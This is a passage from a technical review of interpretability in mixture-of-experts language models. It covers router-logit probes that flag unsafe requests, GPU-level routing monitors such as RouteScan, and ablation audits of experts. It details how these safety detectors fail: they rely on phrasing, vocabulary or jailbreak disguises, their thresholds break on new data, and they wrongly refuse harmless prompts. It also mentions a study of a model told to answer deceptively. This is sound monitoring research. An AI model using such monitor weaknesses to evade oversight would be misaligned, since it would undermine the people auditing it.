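If this link matters in practice, experts should respond more strongly to tokens with higher router logits. This pattern held in OLMoE, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-30B-A3B, in tests on the last token of each of 1,000 Wikipedia titles.

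They also ran a causal test on OLMoE. Keeping the selected experts and their weights fixed, they removed the part of each expert's input that lies along its own router row. For comparison, they removed the parts along 32 other directions taken from the same expert's weights. In 15 of 16 layers, removing the router's direction increased the model's loss 1.6 to 54 times as much as the median comparison did. Experts therefore also use the information that the router uses to select them.

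Load balancing weakens this link. The usual penalty changes every router row on every token, including the rows of experts that didn't receive the token. Ahrac and colleagues trained two models with a billion parameters that differed only in how they balanced the load. The average cosine similarity between router rows at three layers was 0.63, 0.63 and 0.57 with the penalty, and 0.32, 0.18 and 0.13 with a method that only adjusts a bias for each expert.

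This is another reason to attribute the gap instead of the logit. When all rows share a large component, a feature along that component raises every logit without affecting which expert is selected. Wang and colleagues prove a matching result for a simplified model in which all the hidden states share a common direction. Under load balancing, the router ends up giving that direction the same effect on every expert's logit, so the direction doesn't influence the choice of expert.

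### What this means for finding an "honesty expert"

None of these studies looked for an expert that handles honesty, so what follows is inference from their results.

If Herbst and colleagues are right, researchers would need to look for specific operations rather than whole values. Answering honestly involves many operations, such as hedging an uncertain figure or naming the source of a claim, and experts in different layers might carry them out. An expert labeled "phrases that introduce a source" would be relevant to honesty, but the model could also use it to cite a source that doesn't exist.

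Superposed specialization makes a dedicated honesty expert unlikely. A feature for admitting uncertainty might send tokens to an expert that also processes spices and C++ directives, and related features might send tokens to other experts. Disabling any one of these experts would remove only part of the behavior and damage unrelated abilities. It would be better to start with the feature and list every expert whose margin it raises.

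Under the geometry account, a test for whether a router responds to honesty would start with the hidden states. If a model represents its true and false statements almost identically at some layer, the router there can hardly separate them, and even if the representations differ, the router may still treat them the same way. The test would need to cover the response as well as the prompt, because the prompt's routing may not predict the response's. It would also need honest and dishonest texts by the same writer, since an apparent honesty expert could be responding to one model's style.

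A probe on the router logits can combine weak signals from many experts, so an auditor may not need to find one expert that specializes in honesty.

### Routers designed to be readable

Some researchers have tried to make routing easier to inspect by changing the router. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, give each expert a learned vector called a semantic anchor. The logit is

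rᵢ = τ cos(h, aᵢ)

where aᵢ is the anchor and τ is now a learned constant that controls how sharply the router separates experts. An analyst can explain each choice by comparing the token's hidden state with the anchors.

An ordinary router also ranks experts partly by cosine similarity. Its logit wᵢ · h equals ‖wᵢ‖ ‖h‖ cos(h, wᵢ), and ‖h‖ is the same for every expert, so its ranking can differ from a cosine router's only because of the row lengths ‖wᵢ‖. If two rows have lengths of 2 and 1 and cosines of 0.3 and 0.5 with the hidden state, an ordinary router picks the first expert (0.6 against 0.5) and a cosine router picks the second. Cosine routing removes this advantage for experts with long rows. It does not label the anchors, so an analyst still has to look at which tokens are close to each one.

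In a matched comparison over three training runs, the cosine router had a perplexity of 12.57 and an ordinary linear router 12.45. With a different training schedule, the cosine router did slightly better, at 12.52 against 12.57. Using anchors therefore makes little difference to perplexity.

The experts were no more specialized, however. Three language models rated how coherent the typical tokens of 2,041 experts were, and the ratings did not differ significantly between the two routers. The models classed 44% to 54% of the experts as specialists in syntax, such as punctuation or suffixes, and 18% to 37% as specialists in meaning. Ternovtsii and Bilak conclude that the training recipe determines specialization.

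In one worked example, a sentence about a film's release, the experts' top tokens match some of the words routed to them but not others. The word "film" goes mainly to an expert whose top tokens include "film" and "movie", with a weight of 0.95, and "December" goes to an expert for the names of months. But "reviews" goes to an expert whose top tokens are a hyphen, "und" and a percent sign. These models all have four layers and between 295 and 559 million parameters, and most learned only from Wikipedia articles.

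Ahrac and colleagues replaced the learned router with running averages. Each expert keeps the average hidden state of the tokens it has received, and new tokens go to the experts with the most similar averages. In a model with a billion parameters, this balanced the load better than the other routers they tested, and perplexity rose only modestly. Each expert's vector has a clear meaning because it is an average of hidden states, although an average over many unrelated tokens may still be hard to describe.

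*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, also by Ternovtsii and Bilak, simplifies the experts as well. Each of the 1,024 experts in a layer reads the hidden state along one direction and writes along another. To see what an expert writes, the researchers multiply its output direction by the matrix that turns hidden states into word scores. One expert promotes "before", "after" and "prior", and another promotes European capitals.

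An expert that writes in one direction can still have several meanings, although the paper describes such experts as monosemantic (having a single meaning) by construction. The researchers inspected all 8,192 experts and judged about 15% to be clear specialists and 65% to mix several meanings to some degree. Most of the others collect very frequent tokens or turn one kind of word into another.

The interventions are the stronger part of the study. The researchers disabled the expert that supported the word "brain" and also blocked the router from selecting particular experts. Blocking one expert for words about time lowered the probability of such words by 34%, and blocking one for places lowered the probability of place names by 23%. Blocking the experts for numbers and for connectives such as "moreover" had almost no effect, because the router rarely selected them on the test prompts.

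Blocking random experts had no effect either, but this is a weak control because the router uses only about a dozen of a layer's 1,024 experts for each token, so a random expert is almost never active. Blocking a different expert that was active on the same prompt would have been a better comparison. Rewriting the place expert's output direction was a more convincing test, since it cut the probability of place names by 46% on relevant prompts and changed nothing on others.

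Shifting a token's position toward an expert's vector also steered the model. For the time expert, this raised the probability of time words by a median of 321% over 44 prompts. Linear routers allowed steering of similar strength, so readable routing isn't necessary for control, but it lets researchers find the right expert without first running test prompts.

These models have only 76 to 84 million parameters and were trained only on Wikipedia articles, and the researchers do not claim the results carry over to larger models with ordinary experts. Steering was also much weaker for the categories most related to safety, at 20% for military words and 19% for legal ones. The researchers suggest that such content may be spread over more experts. All ten categories they steered are sets of words, and there is no comparable list of words for a value like honesty.

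## Reading safety information from router activity

A linear probe is the simplest way to find out whether the routers' scores, taken together, separate safe requests from unsafe ones.

### A probe on router logits

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Manipulating*, trained such a probe for two MoE models that accept images as well as text, Qwen3-VL and Kimi-VL. A model processes the whole prompt before it writes anything, a step called prefill. At the last prompt token, whose hidden state can draw on everything before it, the researchers copy the router logits from every MoE layer into one long list x. Qwen3-VL has 48 layers with 128 experts each, so its list has 6,144 entries. They rescale each entry to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the training set, then fit a logistic regression:

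p(unsafe) = σ(w · x + b)

If p reaches a threshold, the system returns a fixed refusal. Otherwise the model answers as usual. The routers already compute these logits, so the detector adds very little computation and leaves the routing unchanged.

Because a layer's logits are r = W h, any set of probe weights v gives

v · r = (Wᵀv) · h

Router logits are the hidden state multiplied by the router's weight matrix, so a probe on them can use only the information that the matrix preserves. If the probe succeeds, the hidden state contains the safety information and the logits retain it, but the router may not use it to choose experts. Suppose a layer picks one of two experts, and safe requests give them logits of 3 and 1 while unsafe requests give them 5 and 3. The logits sum to 4 for safe requests and 8 for unsafe ones, so a probe can separate the two perfectly, yet the router picks the first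 expert by the same margin every time. Such shared shifts are plausible in real models because load balancing can give all of a router's rows a common component. Subtracting the average across experts from each layer's logits before training the probe would remove these shifts.

Even if safety information changed which experts run, that alone would not show that those experts make the model weigh safety more heavily.

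### Five combinations of image and text

Images are a demanding test because a harmless picture and a harmless question can be harmful together. The HoliSafe benchmark labels the image, the text and their combination separately, which gives five kinds of request. A question about which plants suit the garden in a photo is safe in all three respects. A photo of a disabled parking space and a request for a funny caption are each safe alone but unsafe together. Only the text is unsafe when a user asks how to disrupt a train station shown in a photo, and only the image is unsafe when a user asks what is happening in a picture of a street fight. In the fifth kind, the image and the text are both unsafe.

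The training set had 1,000 requests of each kind, plus 200 ordinary questions about images from another dataset. This made 4,000 unsafe and 1,200 safe requests, so the researchers weighted the loss to balance the two classes. They chose a threshold of 0.4 using separate HoliSafe requests. The first row of the table shows the share of safe requests that each system refused, and the next four rows show the share of unsafe requests that it answered.

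| Image / text / combination | Qwen3-VL | With detector | Kimi-VL | With detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe / safe / safe | 3.0% | 5.5% | 3.0% | 12.0% |
| Safe / safe / unsafe | 50.5% | 2.0% | 97.0% | 1.0% |
| Safe / unsafe / unsafe | 15.0% | 0.0% | 74.0% | 0.5% |
| Unsafe / safe / unsafe | 84.5% | 14.5% | 93.0% | 13.5% |
| Unsafe / unsafe / unsafe | 15.0% | 0.0% | 72.0% | 0.0% |
| Average error | 33.6% | 4.4% | 67.8% | 5.4% |

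The alternatives did much worse. With the best safety instruction in the prompt, the average error was still 23.1% on Qwen3-VL and 62.5% on Kimi-VL. The best fine-tuned versions had average errors of 33.1% and 25.0%, respectively.

However, the average error favors systems that refuse a lot, because four of its five parts count only unsafe requests. A system that refused everything would have an average error of 20%, lower than either model without the detector. Most real requests are harmless. If 10 requests in 1,000 were unsafe, Kimi-VL would wrongly refuse about 30 of the 990 harmless ones without the detector and about 119 with it.

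The detector also lowered accuracy on MMMU, a set of exam questions with images, from 43.0% to 41.5% on Qwen3-VL and from 43.0% to 37.0% on Kimi-VL. Since the detector doesn't alter the model, accuracy presumably fell mostly because the detector refused some exam questions. If those refusals were unrelated to whether the model would have answered correctly, Kimi-VL's drop would mean the detector refused about 14% of the questions.

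On two other safety benchmarks, the share of unsafe requests that the models answered fell from as much as 97% to zero without any retraining. Both tests contained only unsafe requests, so a detector that flagged everything unfamiliar would have scored just as well. The MMMU results rule out that extreme case, but they give little evidence of how the detector handles harmless requests that look suspicious.

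Some of the labels are also debatable. One HoliSafe request pairs a kitchen meme with a question about modern kitchens, and the benchmark labels it unsafe because of the image. The detector didn't flag the request, which counts as an error even though few people would object to the answer.

### Where the information sits

Yang and colleagues retrained the Qwen3-VL detector on parts of the router data. Using only the early, middle or late layers made little difference to how many unsafe requests it caught, but the false refusal rate was 14.5% with early layers, 9.5% with middle layers and 5.5% with late ones. Keeping the eight experts per layer with the largest probe weights gave a rate of 8.5%, compared with 10.7% for eight random experts. With 64 experts per layer, the rates were 5.5% for those with the largest weights and 6.2% for random ones. Many experts' logits evidently carry overlapping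 information, so no small group is essential.

Safety information can also be read outside the routers. A probe on the final layer's hidden state had an average error of 5.3%, compared with 4.4% for a probe on the router logits. This comparison slightly favors the routers because their probe had data from every layer.

Removing one kind of unsafe request from the training set hurt detection much more. Without examples in which a safe image and safe text combine into something unsafe, the share of such requests that got through rose from 2% to 32%. Without examples that pair an unsafe image with safe text, the share of those that got through rose from 14.5% to 83.4%, about the same as with no detector. Training still included requests in which both the image and the text were unsafe, but the detector could catch those by relying on the text. Requests with unsafe text remained easy to detect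 even when their category was missing from training. The detector seems to have learned several separate patterns, some of which don't transfer, instead of one general signal for harm.

### Why reading and steering disagree

The same study tried to make the models refuse more unsafe requests by raising the logits of experts associated with refusal, but average error fell only from 33.6% to 32.1% on Qwen3-VL and from 67.8% to 67.3% on Kimi-VL. The scores used to choose experts for steering were almost uncorrelated with the size of the experts' weights in the detector, and the chosen experts held only a small fraction of the detector's total weight.

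One likely reason is that the detector separates safe requests from unsafe ones, while the steering scores depend on whether the model refused. An expert could respond to unsafe requests in the same way whether or not the model refuses.

Probe weights are a poor guide to individual experts when many logits carry the same information. If ten logits were identical, the regression would give each a tenth of the weight that one alone would get. A small weight therefore doesn't mean that an expert's logit is unrelated to safety.

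Studies of other probes have found similar gaps. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a truthfulness probe in a Gemma model instructed to answer factual questions deceptively. They ranked sparse autoencoder features by how closely they aligned with the probe, and again by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" depended on them. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for 16 features that ranked high only for the probe and 1% for random ones. On held-out statements, with slightly larger sets of features, the difference was smaller, at 12.2% for the features high on both lists and 8.5% for the probe-only features. The probe-only features thus had some effect on the answers, but a feature's alignment with the probe was a weak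 guide to the size of its effect.

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked a smaller Gemma model about invented places and facts. A probe on the model's activations distinguished invented entities from real ones without error, but adding the direction that separated them made the model fabricate more answers. A second detecting direction, based on the model's output vocabulary, was about 83 degrees from the one that produced refusals. By contrast, a single direction could both detect and control whether the model wrapped its output in code formatting. Researchers therefore have to test case by case whether a signal they can read is also useful for control.

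Activations can also affect a model's output when probes recover little information from them, so an unsuccessful probe is weak evidence that a component doesn't matter. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision models that count objects. Swapping the middle-layer activations of certain image regions changed the count, although probes recovered little information about the count from those activations.

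### Inferring routing from processor activity

A probe on router logits requires access to the running model. *ROUTESCAN* (Lv, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that needs only measurements from the graphics processor (GPU). When an expert receives more tokens, the GPU launches more threads, or parallel strands of computation, to run it. In a test on OLMoE, the number of threads rose linearly with the number of tokens across 4,923 expert runs. Thread counts can therefore be used to estimate how many tokens each expert receives. The researchers imagine a cloud provider giving a regulator these counts for each request while withholding the prompts and responses.

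For each layer, RouteScan computes every expert's share of the load and four measures of how widely the load is spread. Suppose a layer's four experts receive 6, 2, 0 and 0 tokens. The shares are 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0, and half the experts are active. The entropy of the shares is 0.56, and e^0.56 ≈ 1.75, so the load is about as concentrated as if 1.75 experts shared it equally. RouteScan then favors features that separate harmful from harmless prompts consistently across several datasets, and fits a logistic regression to them.

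The researchers trained the method on all but one collection of prompts and tested it on the remaining one. They report the AUROC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. Across four models and two types of GPU, the AUROC ranged from 0.919 to 0.999.

These counts cover a whole prompt, which limits what they reveal about its content. In a test with synthetic medical prompts, an attacker with the same data could not recover any names, dates or other exact sensitive details, although the data gave a weak signal of whether a prompt concerned cancer. Token-by-token records reveal far more. *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* reports recovering 91.2% of tokens from expert selections alone, so detailed routing logs need the same protection as the prompts.

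### Separating topic from intent

Lv and colleagues made RouteScan's harmless prompts by replacing the malicious words in the harmful ones and keeping the rest of the phrasing. They plotted the thread data for one set of pairs with UMAP, a method that places similar items close together without using labels. The harmful and harmless prompts overlapped heavily. Linear discriminant analysis, which uses the labels to find the direction that best separates two groups, separated them with an F1 score of 0.892.

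Both results can be true because intent may account for only a small part of the variation. Suppose differences in topic and phrasing spread the prompts over 10 units in many directions, while harmful intent shifts each one by 1 unit in a single direction. An unlabeled map will place each harmful prompt next to its harmless version. A method that uses the labels can find the direction of the shift, and if prompts otherwise vary little along it, that direction separates the groups well. With enough features, such a method can also find a separating direction by chance, so the tests on unseen collections are stronger evidence than this F1 score.

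How much topic can distort a comparison is clear from Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *RARE*. (This is a different group from the one behind SARM.) They measured how far apart the routing weights for two prompts were, using a quantity called Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical routing:

| Prompts compared | Divergence |
|---|---|
| Harmful prompt and its harmless rewrite | 0.10 |
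| Two unrelated harmless prompts | 0.23 |
| Two unrelated harmful prompts | 0.24 |
| Coding and translation tasks | 0.41 |
| Coding tasks and harmful prompts | 0.52 |
| Translation tasks and harmful prompts | 0.71 |

Comparing harmful prompts only with translation tasks can overstate how strongly the routers react to danger. That comparison gives a divergence of 0.71, but two harmless tasks already differ by 0.41, and the divergence falls to 0.10 when harmful prompts are compared with rewrites that keep their topic and sentence structure.

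Even the 0.10 difference may not be due to intent, because the rewrites also change words, such as "destroy" to "create" in one pair. A useful control would be an edit of similar size that leaves both prompts harmless, such as asking for plans to build a bridge instead of a school. If those pairs also differed by about 0.10, the matched pairs would provide no evidence that routing responds to intent.

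Zhang and colleagues also compared the routing for a refusal and for a compliant answer to the same harmful request. On gpt-oss, the divergence was 0.04 between these two responses and 0.25 between refusals of different requests. Routing during the response depended much more on the request than on whether the model complied. That makes it less likely that the routers as a whole determine whether the model prioritizes safety or helpfulness, but an average over all layers and tokens could hide a few selections that matter.

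Matching also matters in the training data. *False Sense of Security* trained probes on harmful requests from some datasets and ordinary prompts from others. The probes were over 98% accurate on new prompts from the same sources. The researchers then made the harmful requests harmless without changing their grammar, for example by turning a question about making a weapon into one about making bread. The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these as harmless. When GPT-4o rephrased the same harmless requests, accuracy rose to 83% to 100%, so the probes had relied heavily on phrasing.

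RouteScan's training pairs use the same phrasing in both classes, so a classifier can't rely on phrasing to tell them apart. It can still rely on vocabulary, because the malicious words appear in only one class. Controlling for vocabulary requires pairs like those in XSTest, which keep the alarming word but change the user's intent.

RouteScan's results on jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safeguards, have a similar weakness. The AUROC was between 0.954 and 1.000 even for disguises that weren't in the training data. But the harmless prompts in this test had no disguise, so the detector could have succeeded partly by recognizing the disguises. Putting harmless requests in the same disguises would test this.

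### How often an expert runs and how much it matters

A study's conclusions can also depend on how it measures an expert's importance. *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (Siddiky, 2026) compared two measures on a model with 32 layers of eight experts each. The first is selection frequency, the share of a layer's selections that go to an expert. The second is gradient sensitivity, which estimates how much the model's prediction loss would change if the router's weights for that expert changed slightly.

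Siddiky ranked experts by frequency and by sensitivity for ten harmless and ten harmful prompts. The top ten experts for the two groups had only three in common when ranked by frequency, but eight when ranked by sensitivity, and all eight were in the last four layers. The final routers seem to have a large effect on the loss whatever the prompt is about. An expert can therefore matter a great deal without distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones, so ranking experts by sensitivity is a poor way to find safety specialists.

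Siddiky also found that most experts had similar averages for the two groups, 216 of them by frequency and 245 by sensitivity. These totals aren't comparable, because Siddiky chose a separate cutoff for each measure by inspecting the data.

The sample is very small, and the prompts were not matched pairs, so the remaining differences could come from topic or chance. Comparing five of the harmless prompts with the other five would show how many experts differ even when the intent is the same. Also, the sensitivity measure is based on how well the model predicts text, not on whether it refuses.

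### Thresholds and false alarms

A detector can rank prompts well and still fail in use, because a threshold chosen on one dataset may not work on another. Suppose harmless prompts score around 0 and harmful ones around 4 on one dataset, so a developer sets the threshold at 2. If the scores on another dataset are around −3 and 1, the ranking is still perfect, but the detector misses every harmful prompt.

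*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* shows an example of this with probes on the hidden states of four models. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. RouteScan had a milder version of the problem. On one combination of model, GPU and jailbreak, its AUROC was 0.954, but its accuracy at the fixed threshold was 84.7%.

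Changing the model affected the probes less than changing the prompts did. Each probe was trained on a base model and then tested unchanged on two models that developers had trained further from it. The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probe's AUROC on XSTest never fell by more than 0.011. Developers may therefore be able to keep a probe when they update a model, provided they recheck it on current prompts.

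At their default threshold, the probes on the base models flagged 59% to 81% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts and at most 3% of ordinary instructions. They also wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless but alarming prompts, and this rate rose to 38% to 68% on the models distilled from a stronger reasoning model. A user who asks how to store bleach safely, or who is writing a crime novel, is therefore more likely to be wrongly flagged than an average false-alarm rate suggests.

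The choice of test set can hide how often a system refuses harmless prompts. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) describes a system that refuses whenever its harm detector flags a prompt. It refused 2.0% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, the same as the model without the detector, but 47.5% of those in OR-Bench.

These figures come from probes on hidden states, but router logits are computed from hidden states, so probes on the logits could have the same weakness. For the vision-language models, the threshold came from the same benchmark as the main test, and the only harmless requests from another source were exam questions, which rarely sound alarming. Harmless requests with alarming words or images would be a more informative test.

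How well a probe transfers to new datasets also depends on the text just before the point where it reads. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, added a short instruction after the user's message telling the model to classify the input as malicious or benign. They ran the probe at the end of that instruction, then discarded the instruction so that the model's answer stayed the same. On datasets the probe had not been trained on, its average AUROC rose by 3.8 points for a Llama model, 3.2 for a Gemma model and 0.6 for a Qwen model.

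An instruction to classify the input as "A" or "B", without explaining either label, helped about as much as one that named harm as the criterion, with gains of 3.6, 2.7 and 1.2 points. An unrelated sentence about the ocean made almost no difference on the Llama model. Most of the improvement in the ranking therefore came from asking for a classification, and naming harm added little. David and Fomin do not claim that their probe measures true harmfulness, even though it transfers better.

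## Testing routing explanations by intervention

An accurate description of when the router selects an expert may not predict what happens when a researcher removes that expert. Suppose expert 17 runs whenever a prompt mentions a hazardous substance, and adds 2.0 to the score of the first word of a refusal. An expert in a later layer also raises this score, by 0.5 when the hidden state already points toward a refusal and by 2.2 when it doesn't. The score is therefore 2.5 with expert 17 and 2.2 without it. Someone who knew only what expert 17 adds would predict a drop of 2.0, but the actual drop is 0.3. Removing only the later expert lowers the score by 0.5, and removing both lowers it by 2.5, so testing one expert at a time would make both look unimportant.

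### Where compensation comes from

Other experts in the same layer can make up for a blocked one. The router selects the next-ranked expert instead, which may do similar work because load balancing encourages some redundancy. Shared experts, which process every token, can also compensate. *Rethinking Routing Exploration in Modern Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes a test that replaced the learned router with uniformly random routing in small language models. In the early and middle layers, this raised perplexity much less in a model with shared experts than in standard MoE models. An explanation could therefore describe the learned router in such a layer perfectly even though the router's choices hardly affect the output.

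Removing an expert also affects later layers, because it changes the hidden states that their routers receive. In *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in a Qwen3.6 model and a Gemma 4 model. At the last token of a multiple-choice question, they replaced one selected expert in up to three layers with an expert the router had not selected. They then compared the change in the gap between two candidate answers' scores with a prediction from gradients and second derivatives. Such predictions assume that the output changes smoothly, but it can jump when a later router switches experts. The average prediction error was 0.055 for Qwen and 0.122 for Gemma, and fell to 0.0002 and 0.0014 when the researchers held the later selections fixed.

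The switches made the effects hard to predict but didn't cancel them. Rerouting slightly enlarged the average effect, which was 91% to 93% of its usual size when later selections were held fixed. Later routing can evidently amplify a change as well as offset it. Xu and colleagues also built a predictor that estimates the switches, and it reduced the error by 22% to 63%, depending on the model and the questions. The predictor currently takes more compute than running the edited model, so an auditor with full access is better off running the intervention.

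### Removing an expert or forcing one in

Suppose four experts have router logits of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and the layer selects the top two, with weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If a researcher sets the first expert's output to zero, only the second expert's output remains, still weighted by 0.27. This measures what the first expert's output contributed. If the researcher instead masks the first expert's logit before selection, the router selects the second and third experts and gives them weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The second expert's weight nearly triples and the third expert, previously idle, now runs, so this intervention measures how well the model works with a substitute.

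A researcher can also force a token onto a different route by raising the logits of chosen experts. This changes the experts' weights as well as the selection. When Athmaram and colleagues forced tokens onto the experts for religious words, the added constant gave these experts a weight of about 0.96, although a top-ranked expert normally has about 0.42. They therefore repeated the experiment with smaller weights. At 0.42, the probability of religious words was still 3.45 times its normal level. At 0.125, an equal share among eight experts, the effect disappeared. (These are the weights before the layer rescales them to sum to one.)

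### Random controls of equal size

Removing enough experts damages a model whichever ones they are, so researchers need to compare removing the chosen experts with removing random sets of the same size. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) used this control in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, where they searched for experts that help recall particular facts. They asked models the same question in up to 42 languages and looked for experts with higher routing weights in the languages where the models answered correctly. For each question, they then masked these experts, usually about 20 out of some 6,000.

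When Bandarkar and colleagues masked the experts they had found for each question, GLM-4.5-Air lost 48.0% of its correct answers and Qwen3-30B-A3B lost 35.5%. The losses were 5.0% and 4.4% when they masked random sets of the same size, and 7.3% and 7.4% when they masked the experts found for a different question. The second control tests whether the experts are specific to the question, because masking experts that help with factual questions in general would also have caused larger losses than masking random sets.

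A random set of equal size can still be a weak control if its experts rarely run or produce small outputs. Athmaram and colleagues therefore also compared the experts for religious words with random experts that ran equally often, and with random experts whose outputs were equally large. Religious words were 3.7 times as probable with the religious-word experts as with the first group, and 6.6 times as probable as with the second.

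*Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* (2026), a study of how audio models judge cognitive impairment from speech, gives another reason for such controls. When a decision has only two outcomes, any group of neurons that shifts it will look specific to one of them. Similarly, in a search for safety experts, removing an unrelated expert might slightly lower the refusal rate, and without a control the researcher could mistake it for a safety expert.

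### A causal audit of three models

The audit by Engmann and colleagues covered four statistics that engineers use to decide which experts to delete when they shrink a model: how often the router selects an expert, the average size of the expert's output, the standard deviation of its activations, and its average routing weight when selected. The audit examined five layers in each of three models (OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite), for a total of 60 combinations of statistic and layer.

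For each combination, the researchers took 200 token positions in Wikipedia text. At each position, they ranked the active experts by the metric, set the top-ranked expert's output to zero, and recorded how much the next-token loss rose. They then restored that expert and did the same with the bottom-ranked one. If the metric predicts importance, removing the top-ranked expert should raise the loss more, on average, than removing the bottom-ranked one.

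The study reports each effect as Cohen's d, the average difference in damage divided by the standard deviation of the differences. All 60 effects were below 0.23. If the differences followed a bell curve, a d of 0.23 would mean that the top-ranked expert mattered more at about 59% of positions, compared with 50% by chance. No combination met the study's criterion, which required a t-test with p < 0.0025 and agreement from a rank-based test. The p-value threshold is strict because each model had 20 tests, and some would pass a looser threshold by chance.

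The researchers then repeated the procedure using the routing weight at the token itself instead of an average over many tokens, partly to check that their test could detect an effect. This ranking passed in one of 15 cases, the last layer of OLMoE, with a d of 0.231.

The difference between this success and the 60 failures is small. The largest of the 60 effects, in the last layer of Qwen1.5-MoE, had a d of 0.222 and a t-test p-value of 0.002. Engmann and colleagues rejected it because the rank-based test gave a p-value of 0.036, but the same test gave 0.019 for the OLMoE result they accepted. Both values are below the usual threshold of 0.05 but above the stricter thresholds the study applied to the t-tests.

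Of the 60 published effects, 44 are positive, including 14 of the 15 for output size. The combinations aren't independent, so this count overstates the evidence, but it fits weak real effects better than pure noise. Engmann and colleagues claim only that no metric had a reliably positive effect, and the data support that. Even if the weak effects are real, they are too small to identify which expert matters at a given token.

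In Qwen1.5-MoE, routing weights did predict how far removing an expert moved the residual stream, with rank correlations between 0.56 and 0.74. But the size of this movement correlated only weakly with the effect on the model's output (0.08 to 0.39), so much of the signal is lost between the expert and the prediction.

A further test on OLMoE measured redundancy among the active experts by removing seven of the eight. In five layers from the first to the tenth, this raised the average loss by at most 0.083, equivalent to an 8% drop in the probability of the correct next token. In the last layer, the average loss rose by 0.431, equivalent to a 35% drop. The median increase in that layer was under 0.02, but at one position in 20 the loss rose by at least 2.6, which cuts the probability of the correct token by a factor of about 14 or more.

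The experts therefore have little effect on most tokens but a large effect on a few. A safety audit would need to test the few tokens that determine whether the model refuses or complies, and Wikipedia text is unlikely to include them.

### Six expert families in Command A+

Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, tested groups of experts instead of single ones in Cohere's Command A+. The model has 218 billion parameters and selects eight of 128 experts, in addition to one shared expert. They recorded routing on labeled texts and formed families of 16 experts that the router especially favored for mathematics, code, general reasoning, Arabic, Chinese and Spanish. They pre-registered the families and their expected roles before removing any experts, so they couldn't adjust the predictions to fit the results.

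They then masked one family at a time and measured the rise in loss on each kind of text. To count as a module, a family had to pass two tests. First, the rise on its own kind of text had to exceed the average rise from masking about ten random sets of 16 experts by more than two standard deviations. Second, under the selectivity rule, the rise on any other kind of text could be at most a third of the rise on its own. This rule compared languages only with languages and skills only with skills.

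| Family | Damage to own text | Threshold from random sets | Largest damage to other text | Verdict from raw values | Verdict with confidence intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) | Pass | Pass |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) | Pass | Fail |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) | Fail | Fail |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) | Pass | Fail |
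| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) | Fail | Fail |
| General | 0.10 | 0.19 | – | Fail | Fail |

Only the Arabic family of experts passes both tests. Removing it raised the model's perplexity on Arabic from 8.2 to 49. Removing any family except the general one damaged performance on that family's own text more than removing random sets of experts did, so most of the families that failed did so on selectivity.

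The stricter, statistical rule compares the high end of the 95% confidence interval for damage to other text with a third of the low end for damage to the family's own text. It reduces the number of modules that pass from three to one. On the raw values, Spanish passes by only 0.002 and code fails by 0.009. The limit of one third is also a choice. On the same values, a limit of 0.30 would have admitted only Arabic and mathematics, while 0.36 would have admitted four families.

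Whether the Spanish family of experts counted as selective depended on the corpus. It was clearly selective on a set of translated passages, but on independent Wikipedia articles, removing it also damaged Arabic enough to put it at the limit for selectivity. The Spanish and Arabic families share only two of their 16 experts, and Salomone and colleagues didn't test whether those two caused the damage to Arabic.

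For mathematics and code, the result depended on the metric. The mathematics family looked selective when the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to correct solutions. When the model had to solve problems itself, removing the family lowered accuracy by 16 points on mathematics and 11 points on general reasoning, so the effect was far from selective. The mathematics test had only 25 problems, though, so 16 points is four problems. Removing the code family left accuracy on 60 programming tasks unchanged, but it raised the loss on the text of programming problems by 1.29 and on mathematics text by 0.62. An auditor who used only the accuracy test might have concluded that these experts do nothing for code.

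Salomone and colleagues repeated the main test without the compression they had used to run the model, and again only Arabic passed the stricter rule. They appear to have defined each family as one set of 16 expert numbers and masked those numbers in every layer. Expert 30 in one layer has no special connection to expert 30 in the next, so this could mix specialists with unrelated experts and make a family look less selective than its members are. The researchers also checked their method on Qwen3-30B-A3B and found the separate language and task experts that earlier work had reported. But the result they report for that check concerns which experts the router uses, so it doesn't show that the removal test would recognize a module.

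Salomone and colleagues did not test a safety family. A comparable experiment would mask the experts that the router favors on harmful requests, then compare the change in refusals with the changes in ordinary skills and in refusals of harmless requests. They suggest that Arabic separates cleanly because its script and vocabulary are distinctive, while mathematics and reasoning share computations. If they are right, a safety family would probably behave more like mathematics, because harmful and harmless requests use many of the same words.

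### Attribution and patching in reward models

In reward models too, a component's apparent contribution can differ from the effect of changing it. Nadaf used the *reward-lens* toolkit to compare the two in ArmoRM and in a Skywork model that gives a single score. Each model has 64 components, counting one attention step and one feed-forward step in each of 32 layers. Attribution divides the score among the components by multiplying each one's output by the scoring head's weights. Patching replaces one component's activity on the preferred response with its activity on the rejected one and measures the change in score.

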